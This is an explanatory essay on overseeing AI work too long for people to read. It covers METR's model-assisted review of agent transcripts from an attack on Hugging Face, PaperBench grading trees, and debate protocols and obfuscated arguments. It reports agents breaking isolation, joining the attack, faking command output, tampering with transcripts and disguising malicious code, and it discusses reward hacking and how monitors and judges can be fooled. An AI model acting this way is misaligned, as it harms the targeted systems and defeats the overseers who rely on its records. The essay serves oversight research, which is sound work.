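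A reviewer who starts from the report can catch a false alarm much more easily than a missed case. If the report describes a click farm as website testing, she may never open the exchanges. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the team had seen was a small amount of advertising spam. This finding is mildly reassuring, but it comes partly from the same monitor, which may have missed worse behaviour.

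Sumers and colleagues split the material partly because a model could review only one exchange at a time. Longer context windows have relaxed this limit, but a user with 300 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each has produced 30 million tokens, about 30 times what the largest common windows hold.

### Reading the record of an attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research study the record at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their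 findings and methods.

Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were several million tokens long. If the average was two million, the full set would be 2.6 billion tokens, enough to fill GPT-6 Astra's maximum input about 2,800 times. A person reading at the speed of the book project's workers would need more than 200,000 hours to finish it.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. For each kind of behaviour they wanted to find, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, the work went roughly as follows:

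1. The model read every transcript, one context window at a time. It listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and random samples of the others. It went back to the transcripts where necessary, sometimes giving a whole transcript to another agent.
3. The analysis agent wrote up how common the behaviour was and described the most notable examples.
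4. The investigators read the write-up and checked some of the passages themselves.

They ran 12 of these sweeps over the full set. The readers at the higher levels could return to the source, a feature Wu and colleagues wanted for their book project but did not build. The whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

Reading one agent's transcript at a time hid how the agents worked together, and the messages made little sense out of context. The investigators therefore had the model pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each context window, and explain them using the surrounding text. They then matched the written messages with the read ones across transcripts. This showed which agents had acted on which requests.

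### How the investigators checked the machine's account

Some checks used facts that did not depend on the model's interpretation. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

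To check for missing transcripts, they had an analysis agent search for the action that had written each of 100 random messages. It found the action for 93 and identified a likely author for nearly all the rest. An earlier, similar test had shown that OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied the larger set.

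These are good checks on whether the record was complete and in the right order, but much weaker checks on whether the model understood what the agents were doing. The investigators judged that by reading selected passages, most of which an analysis agent had chosen.

The investigators did find mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed that agents had faked the recorded output of some of their own commands. A later sweep for this behaviour found it in at least 96 transcripts, but missed several cases they already knew about. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% in one analysis and around 50% in earlier ones with looser criteria.

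Some errors of judgement would be hard to spot in a summary. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The analysis agent that reported this did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Dividing the transcripts among more copies of the same model would not correct a bias they share.

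GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it could detect such lies. The investigation therefore dealt with the problem of length but largely left open whether the model's analysis could be trusted.

Length was still a problem at the top of the tree. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the 12 final sweeps. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available. The investigation led to a public report and informed OpenAI's own. Its findings about particular incidents are more reliable than its claims that something was rare or absent, because a person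 can check a quoted passage but not every passage the model passed over.

### PaperBench's grading tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues), which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code itself. Grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours. *PaperBench* divides the grading for each of its 20 papers into a tree of requirements, developed with one of that paper's original authors.

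The top of the tree requires that the attempt reproduce the paper's main contributions. The next level might list those contributions, and lower levels specify what each involves. The researchers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper. Each leaf is a requirement that the code for something is correct, that it ran, or that a result matches the paper's.

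A model marks each leaf 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others under the same heading, and the score for a heading is the weighted average of the scores below it. A very small tree might look like this:

| Heading | Weight | Requirements below it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 2 | Model built correctly (weight 3): pass. Training code correct (weight 1): fail. | 0.75 |
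| Main experiment | 1 | Experiment ran (weight 1): pass. Result matches (weight 1): fail. | 0.50 |
| Second experiment | 1 | Experiment ran (weight 1): fail. Result matches (weight 1): fail. | 0 |

The score for the whole attempt is

(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.50 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.50

The attempt scores 50% although it reproduced neither result. Starace and colleagues wanted partial credit so that the benchmark would measure gradual progress. But the average doesn't reflect how the requirements depend on each other. If the training code is wrong, running the main experiment means little. The real trees list requirements in order but don't record which earlier ones each later one depends on. Under the rule Ought used for film reviews, where every step had to pass, this attempt would have failed.

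PaperBench's tree splits grading into many small verdicts, but the judging model still reads much of the same material for each one. For each leaf, it receives the paper, the related requirements that come before the leaf, and the agent's files. If the files don't fit in its context window, it ranks them by relevance and reads at most ten. Grading one attempt takes about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per leaf for an average tree. PaperBench's judge is therefore less likely than Ought's judges of film reviews to misread a detail for lack of context, but it can miss code in a file it ranked too low.

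### How accurate the judge was

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared the results leaf by leaf.

| Judge | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall (the share of true cases that a judge finds), and it is low if either is low. The researchers chose o3-mini, which was nearly as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its grades matched the human graders' on 83% of requirements.

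Averaging over hundreds of leaves does not make these errors cancel out. Suppose an attempt really meets 20% of its requirements, all with equal weight, and the judge is wrong 17% of the time on passes and fails alike. The expected score is

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.30

because there are four times as many failed requirements to pass by mistake. The judge cannot have been this lenient with very poor attempts, since the weakest agent averaged only 2.6%. But its error rate may differ from one kind of attempt to another, so a small difference between two agents' scores could come from the judge.

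Starace and colleagues also observed that the more reliable the judge, the less finely the tree has to split the task, but they left this trade-off for others to study. If they are right, such trees will become shallower as models improve, even when the work being graded stays the same length. That would save a lot of labour, because each tree took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and the models of early 2025 could not write reliable ones unaided.

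Other researchers have adopted the method. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) grades agents with the same weighted trees and o3-mini as the judge, on a cheaper version of the benchmark that checks only the code. In OpenAI's tests of o1, scores on that version correlated only weakly with scores on the full benchmark, so they are a rough guide at best.

PaperBench measures what agents can do, and the agents do not see the grading tree. A developer could in principle use the score as a training reward, but Starace and colleagues could not rule out loopholes in trees of this size. Training on the score would reward a model for exploiting any loopholes it found.

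### Comparing the stages with the whole

An average over parts can look good when the whole fails. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs to a program 80% of the time has an average of 80%, but it should complete all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from Tencent, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose using the second figure as the baseline for long tasks.

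Before testing, the evaluator divides the task into stages, each with a condition that a program can check, such as passing a set of tests. The agent then attempts every stage separately, starting from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are already complete. If qᵢ is its chance of passing stage i under these conditions, the predicted chance of completing the whole task is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

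The same agent, with the same tools and instructions, also attempts the entire task from the beginning. Its success rate there is P_observed, and the gap between the two is

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

which Peng and colleagues call the horizon residual. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means that it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

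If the evaluator can also check each stage during the full run, the gap divides into one term per stage, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i in the full run after passing the earlier ones. Peng and colleagues give an example with terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which imply these success rates:

| Repair | Success when started separately | Success in the full run | Contribution to the gap |
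|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The third repair contributes most, so it is a sensible place to start. But the cause may lie earlier. For example, the first repair may have passed its tests but left the code in a state that made the third harder.

A gap near zero means that results on the separate stages predict the result on the full task well, and that a low success rate on the long task may be due to ordinary errors adding up. A positive gap means that doing the stages in sequence makes the agent perform worse. It may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal, or become distracted by its own long history. A negative gap can appear if the agent uses feedback from the full run to recover from mistakes. The gap does not identify the cause, but an evaluator who suspects the long history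 can clear or shorten it between stages, repeat both measurements and see whether the gap shrinks.

Peng and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and none of the studies they reviewed carries out the full procedure, though some come close. In ChainSWE, a test with chains of related bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent's earlier work can make its later work harder, an effect that tests of isolated stages would miss.

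Measuring the gap takes many trials. By the paper's approximate formula, 100 attempts at each of the four repairs and 100 at the whole task would give a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.0 for the gap of 1.41. With 20 attempts at each, the range would be about zero to 2.8. The programs that check the stages also have to be reliable. In one audit that Peng and colleagues cite, a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written for the purpose, but with 32.4% of those from tests taken from existing projects.

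The choice of stages can also affect the gap. A prepared starting point may reveal where the bug is, which the agent would otherwise have to find, and this can create a gap even if the long history does no harm. Two reasonable ways of dividing a task might even give gaps with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would report the range and draw no firm conclusion.

This gap, like the one Wu and colleagues found between ratings of separate tasks and of whole books, can be detected only by judging the whole result. Peng and colleagues expect their comparison to suit programming best, where tests can judge whole results with little effort. For work without such tests, people would have to judge at least a sample of complete results before a developer knew how far to trust the judgements of the parts.

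## Whether a judge that can read everything is enough

If developers can only trust judgements of the parts after checking them against the whole, they might prefer to give the whole to a model and skip the parts. The argument that long context windows have made decomposition unnecessary has three premises:

1. Developers split up work because no available judge could take in all of it.
2. Models can now take in all of it.
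3. A model that has read all of the work can judge it for people who have not.

Limited context windows were only part of the reason for decomposing tasks. Wu and colleagues split books because a novel did not fit in GPT-3's context window, but also because a worker needed 12 hours to read one. In iterated amplification, the model in training already read its entire input, and Christiano and colleagues split questions so that a person could supervise the model.

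The second premise now holds for a novel or a long report, although models still find single facts more reliably than they combine many facts. It does not hold for the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, which are thousands of times as long as the largest common context windows.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier tests of debate, in which two models argue before a judge. In those tests, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they had read. A judge model with a long context window can read the text itself, so it may not need much help with length.

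The third premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that reading the work also overcomes the obstacles of expertise and trust.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The debaters split an argument into claims, picked one to dispute, split that claim again, and continued until the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano had hoped this would lead the judge to the flaw in a huge argument by looking at only a small part of it.

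Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion needs every step, and 99 of them are right. The opposing model has good separate evidence that the conclusion is false, so it can infer that the argument has a flaw, but neither model can locate it. The opponent can honestly tell the judge only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. A judge with time to check ten steps at random will find the flaw 10% of the time.

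Now suppose the conclusion is true and all 100 steps are right, but a dishonest opponent insists that one of them is wrong. The judge hears almost the same debate. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flaw, checking ten steps and finding them correct lowers her estimate to 47%, and checking 50 lowers it to 33%.

Barnes and Christiano call the false version an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can nevertheless claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who always knew which claim to attack could find the factors, which no known method can do in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

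A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will be. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Splitting both assertions in a similar way gives four statements, one of them wrong, and after seven rounds there are 128, still with only one wrong.

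Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, someone could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were long too, and two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

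### What reading everything changes

A current model can read a 100-step argument in one call, or check each step in a separate call, at little cost. Barnes and Christiano had already written that if a developer can afford to check every step, the debaters can write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for flaws. Cheap calls and long context windows therefore help with arguments of this size.

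The checker has to be very accurate, however. If it wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently, it will reject 63% of sound 100-step arguments. If it accepts steps more readily to avoid this, it is more likely to miss a flawed step.

Cases are harder when nobody can write out an argument that a person could check. An experienced engineer who has seen many similar designs may be 90% sure that a new one will fail. An argument that a layperson could check step by step might be thousands of times longer than her reasoning, if one exists at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about computations. The argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version another AI system can judge is quite short. The judge model could easily read the short version, but the person would have to trust the judge model's verdict.

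A comment under *Debate update* extends the problem to iterated amplification. A tree of subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer, and a person cannot always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding the whole tree. The book project avoided this danger because a fixed rule split the task, so the model could not choose misleading parts.

### Debating with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, Alice, splits a claim into a few subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice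 gains points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they are inconsistent in the other direction. The points at stake grow with each round.

For the false 100-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the step she picks is probably right. Bob's 99% estimate that this step is right is then off by only one percentage point, and Alice gains almost nothing.

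Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a sound argument. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but each estimate is again off by only one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims must have only a small effect on the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance of error in any subclaim and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100. If it needs most studies of a drug to be favourable and two-thirds of them are, ρ is only 4, because a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

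*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure in a simpler protocol. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. If the argument is not too sensitive, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The table gives the lowest chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate, assuming the rules allow that degree of sensitivity and each level has the same structure.

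| What the conclusion needs | ρ | One level of subclaims | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies, when 50 are said to support it | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority of studies, when two-thirds are said to support it | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For a conclusion that needs 100 separate steps, a reliable verdict takes on the order of 100 human checks. Further assumptions about how people judge might still allow a better protocol, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that a protocol could "read the code" of human judgement.

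Prover-estimator debate also requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim of an honest argument and that Bob has computing power comparable to hers. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, Irving added that the guarantee fails if Alice is the stronger model, because she could then make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues prove one that holds for each question. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

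Even when an argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still loses on average, but the protocol also rejects true conclusions for which Alice has no stable argument. In the discussion under the summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Li and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That is sensible advice about drug trials, but people also need to judge claims such as that a program has no security hole, which is false if a single function has one.

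### Tests with models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play a prover-estimator game, but the agents learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This result suggests that ordinary training may not find the best strategies described by the theory. The paper appeared a month before the corrected theorem, so it did not test the final version.

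Simpler kinds of debate have done better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, as long as the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when Opus 4.6 was the debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. The two results are compatible if the weaker judges in the second study were below the threshold in the first. They also give a reason not to assume that a cheap model can replace a human judge in a debate.

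*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) goes further and trains models on the verdicts. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, compared with ordinary training on another model's feedback. But the paper leaves tasks that no program can score for future work, though it notes that scalable oversight would be most valuable there. In other 2026 experiments, debaters learned to exploit the judge.

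These results are encouraging for debate in general, but they do not show that it can handle long obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, still assumes good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments.

### Work that resists splitting

A broader objection to decomposition, which applies even if everyone is honest, is that people who each see only a little of a hard problem cannot divide it well. For example, ten engineers designing a device spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another. The best fix for a faulty sensor may be a software change, which only someone who understands both is likely to see. If a hundred engineers each had a tenth of the time, few would understand enough to notice this. The poor results of Ought's Relay experiment fit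 this pattern.

The objection also applies to expertise. A business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants but cannot tell whether the draft achieves it, and her lawyer knows the law but not the business. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have had a financial reason to solve this problem for centuries but still have no general solution.

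One reply is that copies of a model would not compete for promotion or credit, which would remove some of the trouble in human organizations, but perhaps not most of it. Colleagues with the same aims still struggle to work out which part of a project caused a failure, or how much work a request will create for someone else. Honest colleagues can also spread errors. If an answer deep in a tree contains an alarming but false claim, each person above may think it important enough to pass on.

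Another reply is that organizations made up of copies can have much better procedures, because a developer can spend months perfecting a procedure once and then give it to every copy. This reply is more persuasive because human organizations have to teach their way of working to each new employee. Sandlund's experiment gives it some support, since a small model learned from worked examples to split documents far longer than those it had trained on.

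A third reply is that the tree can be far larger than any human organization. If each model asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels contains about 2¹⁰⁰ calls. But organizations do not generally coordinate better as they grow, so there is little reason to expect size alone to help.

Some work clearly divides well, including factory production and parts of mathematics. But a general method of oversight needs much more than a few such cases, because a single important subproblem that nobody can divide may spoil the result.

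If the objection is right, it partly supports the argument for long context. A model that holds the whole design in its context window can connect the sensor with the software without meetings. But the person relying on that model is like the business owner, with a complete draft and no independent way to judge it.

### What a person gets from one verdict

A model that has read a novel may rate a summary of it as accurate. A user can check that rating by testing the model on books she knows, asking it for evidence or reading the novel herself. With a tree of 200 leaf summaries, she can also choose 20 passages at random and compare them with their summaries, which would take about 50 minutes of reading at the speed of the book project's workers. If all 20 summaries are right, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the 200 are wrong.

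Spot checks are useful if the final summary depends on most of the leaves being right. They don't protect against a single misread page that changes the story, and they don't show whether the higher summaries left something out. Like the debate protocols, they work for conclusions with plenty of independent support but work poorly when any one error can overturn the conclusion.

Checkable leaves also limit how much people have to trust the model. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about his research on debate, Sam Bowman described the hope that every answer people rely on would rest on something a human had fully understood. The model would be a tool for reaching that understanding, and people would not have to defer to it much.

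If the same model is used at every node of the tree, much of this protection depends on the person's own checks. More copies can correct one another's random errors, but not a bias they share. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol read agents' transcripts for METR, it tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

Splitting the task can still make the verdict more trustworthy when every part goes to a copy of the same model. A copy that sees only one page may not know which answer would support a false conclusion elsewhere. Radhakrishnan and colleagues similarly found that a user's misleading suggestion had much less effect when the model answered subquestions in separate calls. A judge that reads the whole book sees both the evidence and anything the author added to influence the verdict.

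*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measured how often one model could mislead another from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and instructions to argue for wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model that was not shown the instructions, questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases when Sonnet simply argued for it, and in 9.1% when Sonnet used a more strategic approach. The difference could be due to chance.

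The verifier thus rejected more than nine in ten false answers, which is better than the worry about related models might suggest. But the experiment tried only two kinds of deception, and neither model had been trained to defeat the other. It also tested whether one model could persuade the other, not whether both would make the same mistake, because Sonnet had the right answer throughout. If both models had reached the same wrong answer, the verifier would have been less likely to reject it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies a similar exchange between models, warns that a strategic prover or two colluding models could defeat the method.

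Using a judge from another developer might reduce shared errors, but it could also leave the judge unable to follow the author's reasoning. Irving's condition for prover-estimator debate was that the two sides know much the same things. A developer therefore wants a judge with the author's knowledge but not its mistakes, and may have no good way to tell whether it has one. *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, which describes debate training with a single model as judge, assumes that developers have already aligned the judge, for example by tuning it on a small set of human judgements. This is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but it assumes much of what oversight is supposed to establish.

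### Proofs that a program can check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check mathematics. The manuscripts are hard for any judge to evaluate. A proof usually needs every step, so one error can invalidate it, and the debate protocols exclude arguments that are this sensitive. Checking a proof can also take expertise that very few people have.

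A formal proof splits an argument completely into individual steps. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them to get 2m + 2n, and rewrite this as 2(m + n), which is even. In Lean, each step has to follow from a definition, an assumption, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic. The checker tests each step without considering the whole proof. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the assumptions, and if one fails, the checker rejects the proof.

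In principle, the checker can therefore handle a proof of a million steps. It can test every step, and because it applies fixed rules, its error rate is far below the 1% that would ruin a 100-step argument. The check works whether or not the author was honest, and even if the same model wrote every step. People still have to trust the checker, but it is a fairly small program that they can inspect and test.

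The checker cannot verify that the theorem means what its author says. A formal definition of "prime number" might accidentally include 1. The assumptions of a theorem might contradict one another, in which case the theorem is valid but applies to nothing. Someone who knows the field has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript. People also have to decide whether a result is new or important. These tasks take much less reading than checking the proof, but almost as much expertise.

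The results in manuscripts without formal proofs are less certain, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could contain errors. A model may be able to read such a manuscript in one call, but it still has to judge every step correctly. If the model that wrote a proof finds no mistake in it, that is only weak evidence that the proof is correct, because the model may repeat the misunderstanding that led to a mistake. Until someone formalizes these proofs, readers depend on specialists or on models whose reliability they have to establish in some other way.

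Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups. The physics arguments of 2020 don't fit easily into either, because they were long chains of reasoning in ordinary language, where one bad step could invalidate the whole argument.

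### Who holds which view

Companies that sell long-context models have come closest to claiming that tasks no longer need to be split. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that long inputs no longer required lossy summarization. However, it was writing about getting work done, not about whether a person can rely on the model's judgement of the result.

The book project member who commented on the Alignment Forum thought the need would shift as the technology advanced, because longer context windows let researchers practise oversight on longer inputs. On this view, the project's procedure could become obsolete while the problem remained.

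OpenAI's researchers turned to methods that don't split up the work when they trained critics. Debate only partly belongs with these methods. It is meant to let a judge decide about work she cannot evaluate alone, but in the recursive versions the debaters still split the question and usually show her only one branch.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that either debate or amplification was sound for a large class of problems. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check this way. They looked instead for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each case. In 2025, Barnes did not rule out that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, and called for experiments with well-trained judges that aim for very reliable answers, not just a measurable improvement over a baseline.
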